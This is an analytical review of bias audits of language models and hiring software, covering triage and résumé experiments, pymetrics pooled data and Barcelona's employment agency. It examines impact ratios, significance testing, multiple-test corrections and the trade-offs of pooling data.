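The Gemini-3-Flash result is doubtful because these extra tests ran on a different online service from the main audit. Each of the three edits changed 18% to 19% of the model's answers, while changing name and gender together in the main audit changed only 11.7%. A difference between the two services could produce that pattern.

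The overall ratios also depend on the mix of cases. Young and Matthews oversampled the most urgent patients, who make up 16.8% of the sample but 5.9% of the hospital's stays. Balancing the complaints also overrepresented chest pain, which accounts for about an eighth of the sample but 8.0% of stays. DeepSeek-V3.1 was most biased on chest pain, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men, so its ratio across the hospital's actual patients could be lower than 2.15.

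### What a race-by-age table would need

The missing race-by-age table matters especially for the Asian result, because GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio depends on age. A racial group with younger patients will have a lower ratio even if race doesn't affect the model's output. In a group with 60% of its patients under 45, 25% aged 45 to 64 and 15% older, age alone would lower the ratio to about 0.98. Only a race-by-age table can separate the effects of race and age.

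The audit had too few pairs to fill one. The estimates below are for GPT-4.1-Nano. They assume the hospital's racial mix and three equal age bands within each group, except that the number of Asian pairs (381) is inferred from rounding. The last column shows the 95% interval for a cell whose flips split evenly.

| Group | Pairs | Flips | Flips per age band | Interval around a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
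| White | 5,477 | 504 | 168 | 0.74–1.35 |
| Black | 2,047 | 223 | 74 | 0.63–1.58 |
| Hispanic | 729 | 75 | 25 | 0.46–2.19 |
| Other | 486 | 50 | 17 | 0.39–2.59 |
| Asian | 381 | 46 | 15 | 0.36–2.75 |

With 15 flips, the split must be at least 12 to 3 to be significant at the 5% level, which means a ratio of at least 4 or at most 0.25. If the true ratio were 1.11 everywhere, a cell with 15 flips would show a ratio below 1 about four times in ten. Young and Matthews leave out cells with fewer than 50 pairs, but that rule would not help much, because the ratio's precision depends on the number of flips, and 50 pairs at GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate yield about five.

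An 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.5 in a single cell requires about 200 flips. At the flip rate for Asian patients, that means around 1,650 pairs per age band, but the audit had about 127. The hospital's records contain enough cases, with roughly 18,000 stays by Asian patients, but the sample was balanced by urgency and complaint, not by race. Filling all 15 cells would take about 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 evaluations per model with a single prompt. Young and Matthews ran about 75,000 evaluations per model, spread over four prompts.

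## Language models that judge job applicants: preferences that differ by combination and by test

In a correspondence experiment, an auditor submits counterfactual pairs of job applications, which differ only in details that suggest the applicant's race, sex or age, and compares the responses. Researchers developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two well-known examples. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with distinctively white names drew 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names. In a study published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

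As the triage audit showed, the method also works on a language model, which an auditor can question thousands of times at little cost.

### Why compare copies of the same application

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues first calculated ordinary impact ratios. They had GPT-3.5 use résumés and interview transcripts to rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as selection, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. When a 4 was enough, it selected white applicants more often, and when a 3 was enough, it selected the groups at similar rates.

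All of these differences could be noise. The pool contained roughly 360 Black, 310 white and 80 Hispanic applicants, and about 23% of all applicants got a 5. (The published shares for the four ratings add up to 110%, so this figure is approximate.) Even if every group had the same true rate, the 95% interval would run from about 0.76 to 1.32 for the Black-to-white ratio and from about 0.64 to 1.57 for the Hispanic-to-white ratio. Both intervals include 0.8, so this pool is too small to reliably distinguish a fair system from one that fails the four-fifths rule.

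A larger pool would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't show whether a disparity came from the model or from real differences in qualifications. Gaebler and colleagues therefore made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and removed or replaced other clues to race or gender, such as the college and any mention of a husband or wife.

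This holds qualifications constant. The remaining variation is mostly the model's own inconsistency, which is about 0.5 points according to the supplement to the published version. If that figure is a standard deviation, the standard error of a gap between two races is only about 0.02 points.

The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports that the models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. According to the supplement, which covers 11 models, hiring rates differed by a few percentage points between groups. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers told it to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance and when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

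The impact ratios for the real applications look much worse. Almost all of the 11 models fall below the four-fifths threshold at some cut-off, and Claude Instant has a ratio of zero at the highest one because it gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5. Small samples and real differences between applicants could explain this, but so could clues to race and gender that the experiment never varied. Removing names and pronouns from the real applications barely changed GPT-3.5's impact ratios, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender from the redacted text. A language model might penalize applicants for those remaining clues, which an experiment that swaps only names would not detect.

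The researchers entered race and gender as separate terms in their analysis and reported one gender gap for all races. With eight versions of each application, they could have estimated a separate gender gap for each race.

### Does the preference for women depend on race?

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, crossed race with gender. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly drawn education, work history, skills and names, and had GPT-3.5 score each one from 0 to 100. Randomization at this scale gives every group nearly the same average qualifications, even though the résumés are not matched in pairs. The table shows each group's score relative to white men.

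| | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.379 | −0.303 | +0.682 |
| White | +0.223 | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black minus white | +0.156 | −0.303 | |

GPT-3.5 favored women over men in both racial groups, but the gap was three times as large among Black candidates. This interaction between race and gender reversed the racial preference, with the model scoring Black women above white women but Black men below white men.

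The pooled racial gap is −0.074, the average of +0.156 and −0.303, and it isn't significant at the 5% level. An auditor who looked only at race would have missed the highly significant penalty for Black men.

An and colleagues don't test the gap among women directly, but they report a *p*-value between 0.05 and 0.1 for the pooled gap. If the four groups are equal in size and the scores vary independently, the gap among women is about 2.5 to 2.9 standard errors from zero. The square of that distance is at least 6, well above the Gail–Simon critical value of 2.71 for two groups, so the reversal is much better supported than any in the triage audit.

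The disparity is also small. If an employer hired everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of candidates would qualify. Compared with white men, the chance of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. Black men's impact ratio would be about 0.91, so the system would pass the four-fifths rule even if an audit reported all four groups separately.

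The journal version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, adds four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary for VoxDev, reports that all five models favored women of both races. It attributes the penalty for Black men to "most models" in one passage and to all five in another.

### An earlier audit with conflicting totals

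In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so a computer can measure how similar the texts are. They added names to more than 500 résumés, ranked the résumés by similarity to real job descriptions, and selected the top 10%. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. The table shows the number of tests with a statistically significant preference.

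| Comparison | Women preferred | Men preferred |
|---|---|---|
| All names | 3 | 14 |
| White names | 7 | 5 |
| Black names | 18 | 4 |

Men did better overall, yet women did better within each race. These two results can't both hold at a single cut-off, because men and women had the same mix of Black and white names, which rules out Simpson's paradox.

The design could produce the conflict in two other ways. Wilson and Caliskan took the top 10% of a different pool for each comparison, so the cut-offs differed. The table also counts wins and ignores their size, so many narrow leads for women can outnumber a few wide leads for men. These totals therefore don't show that the preference between men and women reversed. The comparison between Black and white men is much clearer, because white men's names won all 27 tests.

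Other audits have found different rankings. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, such as in negotiating to buy a car. Black women's names got the worst outcomes, whereas Black women had the highest scores in An and colleagues' experiment. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés for six combinations of race and gender with résumés that had no name, and found that the effects varied by model, job and group.

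Some of that paper's effect sizes are also misleadingly large. It uses Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. When a model gives nearly the same score every time, the standard deviation is tiny, so even a small difference produces a large *d*. For example, a one-point difference on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of half a point, gives a *d* of 2. That is very large by the usual conventions, but a one-point difference may not change who gets an interview.

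### GPT-3.5 favors women in one test and men in another

Gao and colleagues ran a much larger paired experiment, with 14 models and 24,024 Black–white pairs per model. Each model assessed one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. Of those flips, 953 favored the white name and 443 the Black name, a directional ratio of 2.15 and a gap in interview rates of 2.12 percentage points.

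None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names. Nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B, though two of these results would no longer be significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The gender results were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with gender data favored women.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, possibly because developers changed how they train models to behave after the initial training on text. That explanation is plausible, but the older generation consists of a single model. The result for that model also conflicts with other audits, since An and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored women. The audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they gave it different tasks. Gao and colleagues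 asked for a yes or no, while the others asked for a score. An employer can't assume that an audit of one task applies to another, even for a model with the same name.

This experiment could also have shown whether race changes the gender gap. Every gender pair consists of two Black names or two white names, with 24,024 pairs of each kind per model, but the published results combine the two kinds.

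### What a name can signal

These experiments depend on names that suggest race and gender but little else. Gaebler and colleagues chose theirs from North Carolina's voter file, using a statistical model to find the 20 full names that most strongly indicated each combination of race and gender. They had the language models guess the applicants' race and gender, and in most cases the guesses matched the intended groups more than 90% of the time. Which names were used within a group made little difference to the ratings.

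How common the names were made a large difference in Wilson and Caliskan's audit. Their main set of white names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black male names, in line with the sizes of the two populations. With those names, the models preferred white candidates in 85.1% of tests and Black candidates in 8.6%. With white names about as common as the Black ones, the models preferred Black candidates in 51.9% of tests and white candidates in 22.2%.

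The models may therefore have favored familiar names rather than white ones. The distinction may not matter much to applicants, since names common among a minority are rarer in the population as a whole. But it means the direction of the measured racial bias depended on a choice the auditors made.

Names go in and out of fashion, so a first name is a rough indicator of age, though a poor one. This link to age can also distort comparisons by race. Wilson and Caliskan's frequency-matched white names include Virginia and Wilbert, which peaked in popularity in the early twentieth century, while their Black names include Ebony and Latisha, which peaked decades later. A model that responds differently to the two sets of names may be responding partly to age.

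A graduation date is a stronger signal of age, but changing it also changes the applicant's work history. If an auditor moves the date back by 25 years, the older applicant's résumé must show either an unexplained gap or more work experience than the younger applicant's.

### Race and age together

Few, if any, hiring audits of language models test combinations of race and age. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews recent audits, which test for bias by race, gender or caste. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a widely used set of test questions, has two sections that combine attributes. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) describes one as combining race with gender and the other as combining race with socioeconomic status.

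There is some evidence that age and gender interact. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues in which ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified but presented women as younger and less experienced.

Gao and colleagues may already have the data to test whether the racial gap varies with age. Their applicant profiles include an age, which is the same within each pair. If the ages vary between pairs, the researchers could calculate the racial gap in each age band. With three equal bands, GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 flips would give about 465 per band. An 80% chance of detecting a directional ratio of 1.5 requires only 200 or so. Gemma-4-31B, the newer model with the fewest flips, would have about 180 per band, which is slightly too few.

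### Scores that cancel across models or wordings

In An and colleagues' experiment, the pooled racial gap was small because one model treated two groups of people in opposite ways, which is a subgroup reversal. An average can also be close to zero because different models have opposite biases, or because one model's answers to two wordings of a question offset each other, but neither of these is a subgroup reversal.

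In Gao and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names by 2.12 points and Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names by 3.01, so the two biases mostly cancel when averaged, leaving a gap of less than half a point. Applicants to an employer that uses either model still face that model's full bias. The average would matter only to someone who applied to many employers that used different models.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, report the same problem with age. They ran ten gender-bias tests on ten recent models, then adapted eight of the tests to age and socioeconomic status. The models' scores on the BBQ age questions varied widely but averaged close to zero. The researchers explain that the bias "flips sign across models and cancels in the mean".

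That explanation doesn't fit the statistic the researchers describe, which takes the absolute value of each model's net score before averaging. Scores of +0.3 and −0.3 would then average 0.3, not zero. Either they averaged signed scores in this case, or each model gave opposite answers to different questions. The scores for individual models would show which.

The direction of the age bias also depended on the test. The models tended to pick the younger of two equal candidates, but they tended to favour older workers when they had to agree or disagree with general statements about older and younger workers.

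BiasLab, the second of these tests, presents two opposite claims in separate prompts. One is that organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers, and the other is the reverse. Ten models answered each claim 30 times in each of 12 languages. The table gives their average agreement, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The last column is half the difference between the averages for the two claims, and a positive number means a preference for older workers.

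| Model | "Younger workers benefit organizations more" | "Older workers benefit organizations more" | Net preference for older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.05 | −0.82 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | +0.55 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | +0.77 |

Most models rejected both claims. An auditor who used only the first claim would have concluded that all ten models prefer older workers, and one who used only the second would have concluded that most prefer younger workers. Combining the two makes the measurement more accurate because it cancels out the models' general tendency to reject any claim that one age group is better.

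LLaMA 4 Maverick is the only one of the ten models that, on average, agreed that older workers are the better choice. The BiasLab paper instead says that most models endorsed this claim and that LLaMA 4 Maverick rejected both claims. But the paper's formula reverses the sign of the score for the claim about older workers, so the positive scores it reports mean disagreement. The table above restores the original signs.

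### Refusals as missing data

Some models don't give answers that an auditor can score. In Guey and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 never chose between an older and a younger candidate. Gemini 3 Flash gave no usable answers on an opinion survey that was also used to test for age preferences. The researchers dropped all three from their ranking of the models on age, leaving seven.

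Refusing to choose a candidate by age is arguably the right response, but it leaves no preference to measure, so an average across models describes only those that chose. Refusal rates also vary by attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly refused 83% of the hiring questions about age but only 8% of those about socioeconomic status. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting "declined" as a separate outcome, because counting refusals as neutral would treat a policy as a measurement of zero bias.

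Neutral answers create a similar problem. When BBQ questions didn't contain enough information to identify the right person, the six models that Boufaied and colleagues tested usually gave the correct answer, "unknown". This left few other answers for comparing groups.

Missing ratings can also create a disparity between applicants. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, 25.7% of the responses from one model, Mixtral 8x7B, contained no readable rating. If such a model approved 60% of the applications it rated, its approval rate across all applications could be between about 45% and 70%, depending on how it would have rated the rest.

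Missing ratings were 6.3 percentage points more common for Asian applicants than for white applicants, 1.5 points more common for Black applicants than for white applicants, and 1.5 points more common for women than for men. Suppose the model approved 60% of the applications it rated in every group, and an employer's software treated unreadable responses as rejections. Formatting errors alone would then make the approval rate for Asian applicants about 3.8 points lower than the rate for white applicants. An audit that discarded the unreadable responses would not detect this difference.

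## Pooled hiring data: pymetrics and Barcelona's employment agency

Unlike the résumé experiments, hiring records show how real applicants fared, often across many jobs. An auditor has to decide whether to pool the data from all the jobs or test each job separately.

The largest study of this kind covers pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then labels each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

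In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. They treat a "do not recommend" result from the model as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at those with that result.

### One vendor, 1,746 positions

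pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model, and its own researchers had published aggregate results with no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled all the applications. They then tested each position separately, and counted adverse impact when a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

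| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications, 25.9% of their total, to the 82 positions in the Black row. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, mistakenly gives 26% as the share of applicants rather than applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have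 gone forward.

The paper also gives an "aggregate impact ratio" of 0.839 for Black applicants and 0.962 for white applicants. These figures don't match the pooled rates and appear to be averages of the ratios in individual positions. Averaging this way makes disparities look larger, because chance affects which group has the higher observed rate in each position. If two groups of 30 have the same true selection rate of 58.3%, the lower observed rate will still average only about 0.85 times the higher one.

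### The test for a single position

Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then apply a z-test, which measures the difference against the variation that chance would produce:

1. Combine the groups to get an overall rate. Here it is 165 of 300, or 55%.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference, assuming that both groups share this rate: √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 0.061.
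3. Divide the difference by the standard error: 0.15/0.061 = 2.46.
4. Compare the result with 1.96. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a value at least this far from zero only 5% of the time.

This position therefore shows adverse impact. If the model had recommended 24 of 40 white applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.75, but *z* would be only 1.10.

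Without the z-test, small groups would often fail the four-fifths rule by chance. For example, a position might have 30 Black applicants, a very large number of white applicants and a true selection rate of 58.3% for both groups. Four-fifths of 58.3% is 46.6%, so the Black group fails if the model recommends 13 or fewer of the 30, which has a binomial probability of 7.1%. If there are also only 30 white applicants, one group or the other will fail 30% of the time. Also requiring statistical significance cuts these false alarms to about 3% in the first case and 5% in the second.

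*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, also warns that the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error and so triggers easily in samples as small as its own. One of its 34 comparisons fell below 0.8, with a hiring model selecting 50.0% of white men's names and 64.6% of Black women's. That difference also passed a separate significance test, but it came from only 24 invented profiles.

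The z-test assumes that the auditor chose both groups in advance, but here the comparison group is whichever one did best in each position. With four racial groups, each group has three chances to look significantly worse than another, so its false-alarm rate can reach about 7.5% instead of 2.5%. Over 772 positions, that is up to 58 false alarms for Black applicants. The study found 136 significant results, far more than chance can explain. For white applicants, it found 17 before correction, which chance alone could explain because the limit is about 66.

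### Correcting for hundreds of tests

The last column of the table uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, in this case to 5%. For ten positions, it works as follows:

1. Sort the ten *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit equal to its rank divided by 10, times 0.05.
3. Find the last *p*-value in the list that is no higher than its limit.
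4. Flag that position and every position before it.

| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Within limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |

The other four *p*-values in this example are above 0.2. Without a correction, the auditor would flag six positions. The Benjamini–Hochberg method flags four, including the second, which is over its own limit but comes before the fourth, which is within its limit. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which guards against even one false alarm, flags only positions with *p*-values below 0.05/10, so it would flag only the first.

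Among the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants, about four should be false alarms. The 54 positions that the correction removed may still be unfair, since their removal means only that the evidence is weaker. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcing the law, because the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers.

### Does the direction change between positions?

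The disparities in the four positions that remain in the white row look real. These positions drew 5,232 applications from white people, an average of about 1,300 each, so the samples are not tiny. If white applicants had been recommended at the most-selected group's rate, they would have received 1,519 more recommendations. They therefore trailed by 29 percentage points on average, the same gap as in the positions flagged for Black applicants.

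The 5% limit applies to a whole list of flagged results. If Bommasani and colleagues corrected each racial group separately, the results for all four positions flagged for the white group are probably genuine. If they corrected all the groups together, about seven of the 139 flagged results could be false, and these four could be among them.

Even if all four are genuine, they don't show a reversal between Black and white applicants, because the group that did best in those positions could have been Asian or Hispanic.

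Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, which would be a reversal. The study mostly found a hidden disparity, in which small gaps in some positions dilute large gaps in others.

Some of the disparity may also cancel out in the pooled rates. If the models had recommended Black applicants for the 82 flagged positions at the top group's rate, the pooled Black rate would have risen by 7.5 points to about 60%, above the white rate of 58.3%. So if the top group in those positions was usually white, Black applicants either did better than white applicants in some of the other positions or applied more often to positions with high selection rates.

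The disparity also varied by occupation. After correction, 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. Bommasani and colleagues found that grouping positions by occupation hid the adverse impact in every field except architecture and engineering, where the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.65, though that average covers only eight positions.

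### Race and gender, but not age

The main results table covers race alone. An appendix crosses race with gender, but no table includes age, so the study can't show whether the racial gap differs between younger and older applicants.

The appendix contains an apparent reversal. In the table below, a group's shortfall is the number of extra recommendations it would have received if it had been recommended at the top group's rate in its flagged positions, divided by its total number of applications.

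| Group | Pooled selection rate | Share of applications to flagged positions | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 51.9% | 19.6% | 5.5 points |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 19.5% | 5.1 points |
| Black women | 53.0% | 43.8% | 11.5 points |
| Black men | 52.0% | 35.4% | 10.1 points |

Asian women trail Asian men by 2.2 points, while Black women lead Black men by 1.0. Based on the published percentages, about 68,000 applications came from Black women and 85,000 from Black men. With that many applications, even the smaller gap is almost four standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

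However, Black women may have had the higher pooled rate because they applied more often than Black men to positions with high selection rates. They also had the larger shortfall, so they fell further behind the top group in the positions they applied to. The pooled figures are therefore poor evidence that the models preferred Black women to Black men.

The share of Black applications going to flagged positions is also higher here than the 25.9% for race alone. Part of that increase comes from the method, because splitting four groups into eight makes it more likely that one group will have a very high rate by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio.

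### Limits of the pymetrics data

About 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect it. Bommasani and colleagues also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect both problems to make them undercount adverse impact. They probably do undercount the positions and people affected, but the 10.6% is a share of only the positions they could test, and the rate among the rest could be higher or lower.

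The minimum of 30 applies to all racial groups together, so one group can be much smaller. Suppose a model recommends none of 3 Black applicants and 20 of 27 others. The z-test gives a z-score of 2.58 and a *p*-value of 0.01, but it is unreliable with so few people. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives a *p*-value of 0.03.

At the average selection rate, a position needs roughly 90 Black and 320 white applicants before a ratio of exactly 0.8 becomes statistically significant. A position with fewer applicants could have a worse ratio that is still not significant. Because Black applicants are a small minority in this data, the tests are more likely to miss disparities that affect them than equally large ones that affect white or Asian applicants.

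The study also applies a US standard to applicants from around the world. Only about a third of those with a recorded country were in the United States, and the most common city was London.

Adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since a test that disadvantages one group can be lawful if it is relevant to the job. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, and according to Stanford University (2026), they don't yet know why the tools are biased. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune magazine's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

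### The case for pooling

The best argument for pooling is that it makes estimates more precise. With all positions combined, the 95% interval for the Black-to-white ratio runs from about 0.896 to 0.905, whereas an auditor may learn almost nothing from a single small position. US guidelines allow some pooling for this reason. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the relevant clause, under which an agency may consider results from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere, when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

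That clause doesn't justify the pooled pymetrics figure. Many of the positions had enough applicants to test separately, and a model trained on one company's financial analysts is a different procedure from a model trained on another's warehouse staff. Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidance applies job by job, and that pooling a vendor's clients is an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete," reading of it. New York City's audit guidance, by contrast, appears to let vendors merge data from many employers.

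The researchers cite the Labor Department's version of the guidelines, which may outlast the EEOC's. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC says its planned withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, about three positions per model, so an auditor could also pool just the positions that share a model. This would increase the sample without mixing different procedures.

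Some questions still require combining data across employers, because a job-by-job audit can't detect whether the same people are rejected for every position they apply to. Bommasani and colleagues linked each person's applications and found that 10% of those who applied to four positions were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%.

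Buyers of hiring software may see only the reassuring figure. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told HR Dive, a trade news site, that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, and that people tend to trust audited products. She recommends that employers let a random sample of applicants past the first stage and see how they do.

### Barcelona: pooling the stages of hiring

An auditor who looks only at the final result of a hiring process can also miss a disparity. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, covering September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy. An analyst at the agency searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, reviews the results and sends a shortlist to the employer, who makes the final choice.

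Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting was less even. The last column below is the women's rate divided by the men's, so a number above 1 means the women's rate was higher.

| Shortlisting | Women | Men | Women's rate / men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Jobs at €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
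| Jobs over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Galdón-Clavell gives the last ratio as 0.77, but the published rates work out at 0.78.

The hiring figures are weaker evidence of equality than they look. Women's hiring rate works out to 0.93 times men's. A gap of this size would be statistically significant with more than about 3,300 hires, so there must have been fewer. Even with 3,300, the 95% interval would run from about 0.87 to 1.00. The agency also doesn't systematically collect results from employers after sending them a shortlist, so some hires may be missing.

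Disparities at different stages can offset each other because the overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage. If women's ratio was 0.88 at shortlisting, which is the average across the age bands, and 1.06 from shortlist to hire, the overall ratio would be 0.93. On these rough figures, employers would have slightly favored shortlisted women, which would have made up for part of the earlier gap without helping the women whom the analysts had left off the shortlist.

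### Whether women fell below four-fifths

Galdón-Clavell gives no intervals for these ratios and no counts by sex and age, but readers can still calculate how many records the conclusions would need.

For candidates aged 46–55, about 1,000 women and 1,000 men would be enough to show that women's rate was lower, and the data very likely contain that many. Showing that the ratio was below 0.8 would take about 112,000 of each, close to half of all the records. The gap is therefore probably real, but the data almost certainly can't show whether it fails the four-fifths rule.

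The same is true of the 0.786 for mid-salary jobs. If these jobs accounted for a third of the records, the interval would be about 0.76 to 0.81. Even if they accounted for all 497,000, the interval would barely include 0.8. Galdón-Clavell reports *p* < 0.001, but that is for a test of whether women's and men's rates are equal, not whether the ratio is below 0.8.

These calculations treat every record as independent. One candidate can appear in many records, so the true intervals are wider.

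Some of the audit's counts are also inconsistent. Galdón-Clavell says that 24% of records have no gender, which would leave about 378,000, but also that there were more than 240,000 each for men and women, or over 480,000 in total. The size of the group from outside the EU is given as 242, and the agency forwarded 0.077% of the group to employers. Since 0.077% of 242 is less than one, the 242 may be a number of people and the percentage a share of records.

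A large disparity can be clear even in a small group. The agency shortlisted 10 of 285 non-binary candidates (3.51%), compared with 11.89% of men, a ratio of 0.295 with an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.53. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to employers, but this is less informative because the expected number would be only 1.5 at the 0.518% rate for Spanish candidates.

### Hidden disparities and a possible reversal in Barcelona

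Women had lower shortlisting rates than men in all four age bands, with female-to-male ratios of 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.78 from youngest to oldest. The disadvantage was largest for the oldest women but never reversed, so this is at most an interaction between sex and age. Galdón-Clavell describes the gap as widening with age, though it narrows between the second and third bands. About 4,000 women and 4,000 men in each of the two oldest bands would be enough to confirm that the drop from 0.93 to 0.78 is more than chance.

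The results by salary don't show a reversal either, because the ratio of 1.01 for the lowest-paid jobs isn't significantly different from 1. The part-time ratio of 1.03 favors women, but it would be significant only with more than about 57,000 part-time records for each sex.

The comparison by sector is the best candidate for a reversal. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, so their shortlisting rate was 0.46 times men's. In healthcare, women's share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, so men's rate was 0.78 times women's. Men's disadvantage there is as large as that of women aged 46–55. Both results are statistically significant.

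However, healthcare was the only one of the 20 audited sectors with a significant shift towards women. Even if analysts treated women and men equally in every sector, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such result. A correction for multiple tests would show whether the healthcare result remains significant, but Galdón-Clavell doesn't report one.

The cause of the gaps is also unclear. TalentClue's matching method is secret, its search filters include sex and age, and the agency keeps no record of which filters analysts used. The data don't include skills or experience. Education could explain part of the gap, because most candidates with degrees were women, and candidates with degrees were shortlisted about 40% less often than high school graduates.

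The pooled five-year figures also probably overstate the disadvantage women faced by 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, but if women's relative position had stayed the same, that fall would have narrowed the gap only to about 3.3 points. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87.

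The data include no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them from the data set. Selection rates are calculated only from people in the records, so none of these ratios would reveal that a system had excluded an entire age group.

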